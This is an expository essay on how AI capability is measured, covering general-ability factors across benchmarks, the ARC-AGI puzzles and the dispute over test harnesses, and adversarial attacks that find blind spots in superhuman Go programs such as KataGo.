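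Model size could also produce a general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score predicted by the number of parameters. One factor explained 72 percent of the variation that the tasks shared. When he included the number of parameters in the analysis, this factor split into three large ones, which explained 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns argues from this that the single factor is a proxy for size.

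His own results don't quite support this. He had also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100 percent. An analysis with the transformation but without size produced nearly the same three factors, so the transformation was enough to break up the general factor. Size is clearly part of the explanation, but it accounts for just under half of the variation in the 72 percent factor, and the remaining correlation of 0.48 needs some other cause.

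The three factors rise one after another as models get larger. The first covers simple counting and formulas, the second covers logical deduction and sarcasm, and the third, found mostly in the largest models, covers tasks such as tracking objects as people swap them. If larger models keep the earlier abilities while gaining the later ones, they are higher than smaller models in the sense used here, and their scores will also rise together.

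### A deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes two situations that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and each must be improved on its own. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of that work at once.

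AI systems have varied in how general their abilities are. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

The second component of Epoch AI's data gives positive weights to benchmarks on which a model works as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights to benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest, which included GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This suggests that improvements in one area carry over to others only to a limited extent. However, the component is barely larger than chance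 would produce, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence for the contingent view.

A stronger test would use a benchmark for a task that developers have not trained their models to do. If models' scores on it correlated with their general scores, that would support the deep explanation. Such a test is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

Haznitrama and colleagues' experiments come fairly close to such a test. They adapted three tests from neuropsychology: completing a pattern in a grid of figures, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, which fits the deep explanation. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test were almost unrelated to the general average (0.09) and correlated much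 more closely with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles (0.87, from only six models). General progress seems to have carried over to some unusual tasks but not all of them, though with so few models any of these correlations could easily change.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also grouped the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using the same benchmarks except GPQA Diamond. From March 2023 to March 2024, when developers were mostly building larger models of the same kind, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation. From April to September 2024 it accounted for 80 percent. The figure then fell to 64 percent with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1, which run longer before answering. Krakauer takes this as a sign that abilities that used to improve together are becoming less closely linked.

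The last period contains only four models, too few to support any conclusion. For the other periods, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times to see how large the first component could be by chance. With seven models and four benchmarks, it accounted for about 64 percent or more of the variance in 5 percent of the shuffles. Four models would reach that level by chance more often. The figure for the last period therefore doesn't establish that a general factor existed after September 2024, so it can't measure a decline in one. Krakauer calls the result for this period descriptive.

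The evidence for the earlier fall is better. With GPQA Diamond included, the share dropped from 92 percent to 77 percent between the first two periods, with seven models in each. But this happened before reasoning models arrived, so they can't have caused it. Krakauer attributes it to developers specialising, for example by training some models further on code. Saturation might have the same effect. Average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, and as models approach the maximum on a benchmark, the small differences that remain depend more on chance.

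Krakauer also claims that, beneath the general factor, gains in one ability come with losses in another, but his evidence doesn't establish this. After he subtracted the first component from the scores on all five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. The subtraction itself produces this result. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores adds up to roughly zero. If the remainder is above zero on one benchmark, it has to be below zero elsewhere, and the average correlation has to be close to −0.25 even if no ability harms any other. In the scores that Krakauer had adjusted for release date, all ten correlations were positive, which is hard to reconcile with a trade-off.

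The subtraction does group competition mathematics with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming. Other analyses have found different groupings. The *ADELE technical blog* says that earlier work found one, two or three factors in language models, and it attributes the disagreement partly to changes in which models existed at the time.

### Why one index fails for people and models

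Epoch AI's index turns the general factor into a number. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the formula behind it:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model whose capability is 2 units above the difficulty scores 88 percent, one exactly at the difficulty scores 50 percent, and one 1 unit below scores 27 percent. Epoch AI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the known scores.

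Lewis accepts the index's ranking of models but not the distances between them. The curve determines how many units separate two scores, and a different curve could fit the data about as well. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because people write new ones to distinguish between existing models, and since 2024 many of these have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The index may therefore have come to favour the strengths of recent models, and Lewis suggests that this could explain some of the apparent speed-up in AI progress in 2024.

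The formula has a more serious problem when it compares models with people. Whoever has the larger $C$ must have the higher expected score on every benchmark, so the formula can't put a model ahead of people on one test and behind them on another. But test results show both. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scores about 95 percent, while skilled people from other fields score 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing. On VPCT, a test of simple visual physics, three ordinary volunteers scored almost 100 percent, while many models do badly.

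A September 2026 extension of the index deals with this by giving every test-taker four abilities. It includes nine tiers of people alongside the models, from average adults to experts and committees of experts. The expected score is

$$c + (1-c)\,\sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - d)$$

where $c$ is the score from guessing, the $\theta$s are the test-taker's abilities, the $a$s are positive weights showing how much each ability counts on that benchmark, and $d$ is the difficulty. Suppose a person has 2 units of puzzle ability and −1 of scientific ability, and a model has the reverse. With no guessing and a difficulty of 0, a benchmark that uses only puzzle ability gives the person 88 percent and the model 27 percent. A benchmark that uses only scientific ability reverses the scores.

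The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most. The comparison describes the end of August 2026:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, visual physics | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, research-level mathematics | Above all nine tiers |
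| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and remote work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly easy questions | People ahead, but no leading model has taken the tests that best define this axis |

In the second row, every model since 2023 scores above all the people, including experts, although nobody thinks the 2023 models were better scientists than the experts. The benchmarks reward recall across a whole field, while a specialist knows one part of it well. On a set of questions about hazardous chemistry, for example, people with doctorates in chemistry scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent.

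### How much the four axes can bear

Four axes predicted scores left out of the fit far better than one axis did, which is good evidence that people and models differ along more than one dimension. What those axes are, and where people fall on them, is much less certain. Only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and a typical test-taker has about six scores.

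Some of the human scores are also based on a single person. On the hardest MATH problems, the score for skilled generalists (40 percent) comes from one computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics, and the score for experts (90 percent) comes from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Because there was so little data, repeated runs of the analysis first produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The first is a strict ordering of some human tiers. For example, an expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as its members. The second is weaker and can be overridden by the data. It assumes that each new release in a family of models improves on the one before. With both assumptions, all the runs produced the same four axes.

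The fit assumes that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, so it cannot be evidence that experts are at least as high as generalists. It is also only weak evidence that each new model is higher than its predecessor.

Even so, the ten runs gave different results for where people stand. In six, the best models had probably passed average people in fluid intelligence. In the other four, they had not, but they were about to pass every human tier on the agentic axis. Both versions fit the scores equally well. In the six-run version, if the recent trend continues, models would match experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. That would close the largest gap in people's favour, but the 95 percent intervals are several years wide, and the analysis predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

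### The jagged profile

Language models perform unevenly within single tests as well as between them. In Haznitrama and colleagues' search task, a player opens boxes to find a token, which then reappears in another box. The player should avoid opening boxes that can no longer contain it. People did well without a record of their earlier moves and nearly perfectly (98 percent) with one. Their main difficulty was remembering their earlier moves. The models always had the full record, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 63 percent with pictures alone and 99 percent when the same information was also given as text.

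The pattern test showed a similar contrast. People scored about 81 percent on the picture version and about 44 percent on the symbol version, whereas models did better with symbols. The human samples were small (11 people in the search task and 9 in the symbol version), and the picture score came from an earlier study.

The researchers also checked whether the versions of the tests that were hard for people were also hard for models. For eight of the ten models, the correlation was close to zero or negative. For the two strongest, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it was 0.72 and 0.79, about the same as the median correlation between two people (0.79). In this small sample, the most capable models were therefore the most similar to people in which versions were hard for them. The models came from different developers and differed in far more than size, so this comparison can't show that scale caused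 the similarity.

In late 2026, an entrepreneurship professor tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release on tasks that would take people much longer. One was to turn a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into a public website. The professor found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the second was a childish game. The model also explained confidently why the rhythm of a poem mattered without considering what Auden had written about it. It fixed each problem in minutes once the professor pointed it out, but it had noticed none of them itself.

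For another task, original research, the model found a question about company registration fees, gathered public data and wrote a paper that the professor thought better than what he would expect from second-year PhD students. The paper was 182 pages long because the model had added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. He thought the remaining weaknesses were in taste and judgement, whereas earlier models had made simple mistakes or invented facts. This is one person's assessment, without a human comparison group, and taste is harder to score than arithmetic. He wasn't always sure whether he was seeing a weakness of the model, a difference in taste or an unclear request.

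Weaknesses of this kind matter for definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition based on the theory of human abilities most psychologists use, which places a general factor above broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge. In Krakauer's summary, an AI qualifies if it matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues assess ten abilities separately, which produces a profile. A single average would hide gaps in versatility. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would average 90 percent and still lack an ability that every well-educated adult has.

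### Separate axes for people and models

Models can differ from one another along almost a single dimension and still differ from people along others, because a weakness that all models share doesn't show up in comparisons among them. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on science questions and 20, 30 and 40 on visual puzzles, while three people score 20, 30 and 40 on the science and 60, 75 and 90 on the puzzles. Within each group the two tests correlate perfectly, so a single dimension accounts for all the differences. Across all six test-takers the correlation is −0.56. An analysis of the models alone would find one dimension but would not show that every model scores lower on the puzzles than every person.

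Lewis gives a similar explanation of the jagged profile. Human brains resemble one another, and so do language models, so each group has its own axis, but the two axes are only weakly related. Krakauer says models resemble one another partly because most share the same basic design and learn from overlapping internet text. Neither axis is the natural standard for the other, which Lewis illustrates by imagining a bat scientist who admires human vision and finds human echolocation atrocious.

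Each model in the invented example is higher than the one before, but continuing along the same line would not make a model higher than the people, because it would reach 100 on the science questions with only 45 on the puzzles. To overtake people on both, developers would have to get a larger gain on the puzzles for each gain in science, perhaps through different training data or a different training method. We cannot tell from standard benchmarks whether scale alone would do this if few of them test tasks that are easy for people and hard for models.

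## The ARC puzzles: learning a new rule from a few examples

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, designed the ARC puzzles to be easy for people and hard for machines. He published them in 2019 with a definition of intelligence that skill alone does not satisfy.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can "buy" any level of skill at a chosen task, as Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). That skill is a poor guide to how the system would cope with a task nobody prepared it for. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is

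$$\text{efficiency} \approx \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what that practice covered. The full definition averages over a range of tasks. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20,000. They tie in a ranking by scores, like the one used here for "higher", but the faster learner is more intelligent under Chollet's definition.

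The formula also explains why Chollet didn't expect scale to produce intelligence. More training text raises a model's skill, but the text also counts in the denominator. According to *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025), he thought much of the apparent progress in AI came from interpolation, which means handling new cases that lie between familiar ones.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all the word means. It also asks what kind of efficiency Chollet has in mind. A system can learn from little practice and still waste computing power.

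### One puzzle, step by step

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

In one puzzle from the public set, every input is a 3-by-3 grid with some cells coloured and the rest black, and every output is 9 by 9. A good guess at the rule is that the output has nine blocks, one for each input cell, and every block whose cell is coloured contains a copy of the input. A more obvious guess is that each coloured cell becomes a solid 3-by-3 block, but this doesn't fit the examples, whose outputs contain copies of the whole input. If only the top-left and centre cells of the new input are coloured, the answer has one copy in the top-left block and one in the centre, which makes four coloured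 cells. Enlarging the picture would have made 18. The answer counts only if all 81 cells are right.

Solving the puzzles requires no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas about objects, shapes and space. Each puzzle has its own rule, and official scoring uses hidden puzzles, so memorising published solutions shouldn't help.

### From 3 percent to 92.5 percent

The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models then became much larger but still did badly. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that even the models of March 2026 perform poorly on these first puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, if they answer without reasoning first.

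Scores rose once models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoned at length before answering. A preview version of o3 reached 75 percent at $200 per puzzle and 88 percent at more than $1,000, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had also reached 75 percent, at 49 cents per puzzle.

The foundation had released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules, and people need about 300 seconds for each one, compared with 30 for the originals. The average human test-taker scored 60 percent. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0 percent. Fourteen months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent.

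A correct grid doesn't prove that the solver could use the rule for anything else. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a system that has found a rule in ARC-AGI-1, where the best scores are close to the maximum, can reuse it in closely related tasks. For example, someone who understood the copying rule above could also work backwards from an output to its input.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the still grids with small video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press a key, see which shape moves, and work out by trial what the guards do and what ends the level. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine mechanics from the earlier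 ones.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system takes $a$, it earns

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a limited bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has six levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, and a system finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.06. The levels have weights of 1 to 6, which add up to 21, so the game score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.19) / 21, or about 8 percent, although the system finished half the levels. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for as long as it likes between them at no cost to its score.

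At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's article *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A revision in April replaced this with an easier baseline to match, a player nearer the middle of those who had finished the level. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6's launch score was 0.25 percent in the first reports and 0.50 percent in the revised paper.

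ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games because it kept a game only if at least two of ten people finished every level. This does not mean that the average person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible because the scoring formula squares the inefficiency of slow human players too.

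On the hidden games the foundation uses to test commercial models, the best score in March 2026 was 0.50 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July, about 18 times the 0.43 percent that Alberto reports for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent later that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September.

### The dispute over the harness

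These scores come from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and this one is deliberately minimal. The model receives the current frame, replies with a move, and can carry forward any notes it writes in its reply. It loses its private reasoning after every move, so it keeps its reasons for a move only if it wrote them down. In the version OpenAI examined, the harness also dropped the oldest parts of the conversation once it passed 175,000 characters.

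OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize has since added a second condition, the Provider Adapter harness, which allows context-management features of this kind. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before a move. The costs are for a whole run.

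| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the second harness beats Astra at maximum effort in the first by 34 points. It also corrects a widespread comparison, repeated in The Next Web's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent.

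The set has 55 games, so the best Standard run cost about $475 per game and the best Provider Adapter run about $340. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. It estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

Which harness is fairer depends on what is being compared. The Standard harness tests every developer's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should succeed under them. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to the conditions people played under, because human testers could remember their own reasoning. Chollet accepts settings that are available to all of a developer's customers and were not built for ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects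 harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

The second kind can raise scores just as far. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The paper reports 99 percent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize has not verified these scores, and the team reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Such gains may also not carry over to other games. In an earlier test by the foundation, a harness that researchers had designed around three public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

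### Separating the causes

The harness is the easiest cause to isolate, because the same model can play with and without it. It raised Astra's score at maximum effort by 36 points.

The effect of running time can be isolated in the same way. On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum, with the same parameters. (The 35.2 percent with no reasoning effort doesn't fit this pattern. ARC Prize ran each setting once and does not explain the result.) On the Provider Adapter harness, effort made almost no difference to the score, so much of the extra reasoning on the Standard harness may have gone into re-deriving what the model had already worked out. The run at maximum effort was also the cheapest of the six, presumably because a model that has worked out a game finishes it sooner.

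It is much harder to say why one model is better than the last. Reinforcement learning trained o1 and o3 to reason at length, so its effect is hard to separate from that of longer running time. The models may also have improved by practising on similar puzzles. The foundation describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. It believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of numbers with no mention of ARC, referred in its reasoning to the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much that raised its score.

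For ARC-AGI-3, the best evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game built from common mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, and Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format had become public. ARC Prize attributes the ARC-AGI-3 gain to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on.

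Size has the weakest support as an explanation. A system called CompressARC, which trains only on the puzzle in front of it, solves 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1 according to ARC Prize, so a modest score doesn't require much data. The best entry in the 2025 competition had only 4 billion parameters, small for a language model. It trained on artificial puzzles and adjusted its parameters further during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that this entry scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents per puzzle. A few months earlier, o3 had scored 3 percent on a different hidden set. But CompressARC and the competition entry did only this kind of puzzle, and the general models that score above 90 percent are probably far larger. A clean test would compare models that differ only in size, as the scaling-law experiments did.

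On the third benchmark, systems that must run offline are still far behind. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a score of 16.5 on the hidden competition games, where entrants have nine hours and no network access, so they can't call a commercial model. It argues that perception limits such systems more than planning does, because they receive the picture as a grid of numbers. The foundation had concluded the opposite from Opus 4.6's score of 97.1 percent on a familiar game, but a harness designed for that game may have handled part of the perception for the model.

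### Learning in a game and learning in training

ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems, which would need much more exploration to solve the games. But with the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

But the benchmark counts only experience within the game, whereas Chollet's formula also counts what the player knew beforehand. A language model starts with an enormous amount of prior knowledge. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much text.

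Not all of that text is necessary for learning a language. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition, lets entrants use at most 100 million words. Its organisers, Warstadt and colleagues, reported in 2023 that the best entries scored higher on its tests than models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly cover grammar and sentence comprehension, which is far less than a commercial model can do. Better training methods can therefore make up for a lot of missing data, at least in those areas. The networks may go over the same text many times, though. Children also see, touch and talk to people while they learn, so a count of words leaves out much of their experience.

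Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. He expected a student who practised for only 100 hours and also did well to have the better career.

Sutskever's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised the possibility that people don't start from nothing either, because evolution has prepared their brains. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement, but found it less convincing for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people learn those quickly too, they probably have a better way of learning. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as a sense of space and quantity.

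Astra's results came ten months later and count against the broadest version of Sutskever's claim, since the games were hidden and the model learned them in fewer moves than people. They don't settle the narrower version, because he was mainly talking about how much a model gains from training. During a game, the model's parameters stay fixed and it learns by reasoning about what it has seen. A model could need vast amounts of training before it can learn a new game quickly, so both observations could be correct.

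For puzzles of this sort, the scores no longer support the view that language models cannot work out an unfamiliar rule and therefore differ in kind from people. That view was reasonable before 2024. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. This objection applies equally to the models' earlier failures and their recent successes. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside them.

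In its notes, Astra describes a game in a compact algebra of its own, listing the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the moves to make in order. A person might plan in much the same way without writing anything down, or might recognise the situation at a glance. The action counts can't show which of these a person does, or how much of Astra's speed comes from earlier practice. To find out how much practice contributes, researchers would need to know which puzzle games Astra saw in training.

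## Go and chess programs: stronger play and unusual mistakes

We know exactly what AlphaZero trained on, which is rarely true of language models. DeepMind gave the program only the rules of chess, shogi or Go, and it learned everything else by playing against itself. KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019, learns in much the same way. Both play far better than any person, so we can use them to check whether such a strong program still makes mistakes that people don't, and whether people can learn what it does better.

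### Self-play and search

For each position, the network produces a probability for every possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead. It follows a promising line of moves to a position it hasn't examined yet, gets the network's estimate for that position, updates the estimates for the moves that led there, and starts again from the current position in the game.

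Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B 30 percent. The search examines mostly A at first, finds a strong reply to it, and then examines mostly B. Training then raises the network's probability for B in that position, so next time the network gives the better move a higher probability before any search. When the game ends, training also adjusts the network's estimates of the chance of winning towards the actual result.

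Developers can increase the number of self-play games, the size of the network and the number of positions searched per move. Searching more positions adds computation during play rather than during training, and it makes a large difference. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo's strongest network at the time played like one of Europe's hundred best players without any search. When it searched 4,096 positions per move, it was much stronger than the best human players. Training that network took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics chip, compared with 513 for an early version that already beat two other leading programs.

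### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, called an adversary, only to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It started from random play, trained against early and weak versions of KataGo first, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies to its own moves.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which found a different way to win. Training the second adversary took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

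| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between 82 and 72 percent could be chance, but the overall decline is clear. More search helps, but slowly. KataGo still lost most of the games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

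The adversary nevertheless loses to amateurs. KataGo is higher than an amateur, in the sense used here, if the tasks are only games against people. If we add games against the adversary, neither is higher, because the amateur wins those and KataGo loses them.

KataGo seems to have lost one weakness and acquired another as it improved. The adversary that beat the strongest network also beat one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but it did badly against a much earlier one. An attack that worked on that early network did badly against the later ones.

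### The circular group

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few empty points left and cannot be defended. Instead it plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

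For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent. This estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. To see where the error arises, Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but in the 26th a few channels differed sharply. Training KataGo on ring positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

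People can repeat the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned it from records of the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used circular groups to beat several other top programs, including Leela Zero. The adversary itself, without further training, won only 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero, partly because it was still predicting KataGo's moves.

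### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from ring positions. By May 2023 this had worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the retrained network, it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

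Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with later versions of KataGo. They also tried a more thorough repair of their own, which alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The table shows the ring attack trained against each network. The cost is the adversary's training as a share of the computing power behind the network it attacked, and for the nine-round network that includes the earlier adversaries. (The 10 percent in the first row differs from the 14 percent above because Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of KataGo's training.)

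| KataGo network | Cost of the attack | Win rate at 4,096 positions | Win rate at 65,536 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no repair | 10% | 97% | not reported |
| May 2023 | 13% | 47% | 18% (at 100,000) |
| December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% |

The May 2024 network had received nearly twice as much training as the June 2022 one, and much practice on rings, yet it lost 75 percent of games at 4,096 positions. The rise in losses from 47 to 75 percent doesn't show that KataGo was getting worse, because the adversaries also differed. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games at 512 positions without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a place where the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

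After nine rounds of repair, KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against, but it still lost to the next one. The rings in the different rounds look to a person like variants of one trick, and someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all. The repaired network was also weaker than the original, which won 66 percent of the games between them with equal search.

Wu had suggested that the weakness came from the design of KataGo's network. The network is convolutional, meaning it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and it might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.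 An adversary adapted to it still won 78 percent of games with a ring, even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. The program had far less training than KataGo, so a larger transformer might do better, but the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation.

That leaves self-play as the most likely cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same misjudgements. If neither side evaluates a ring as vulnerable, neither tries to capture one, and training produces few games that would correct the error. Tseng and colleagues reached this explanation by elimination and did not train a comparable program another way. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to later versions of KataGo.

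### Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to champions

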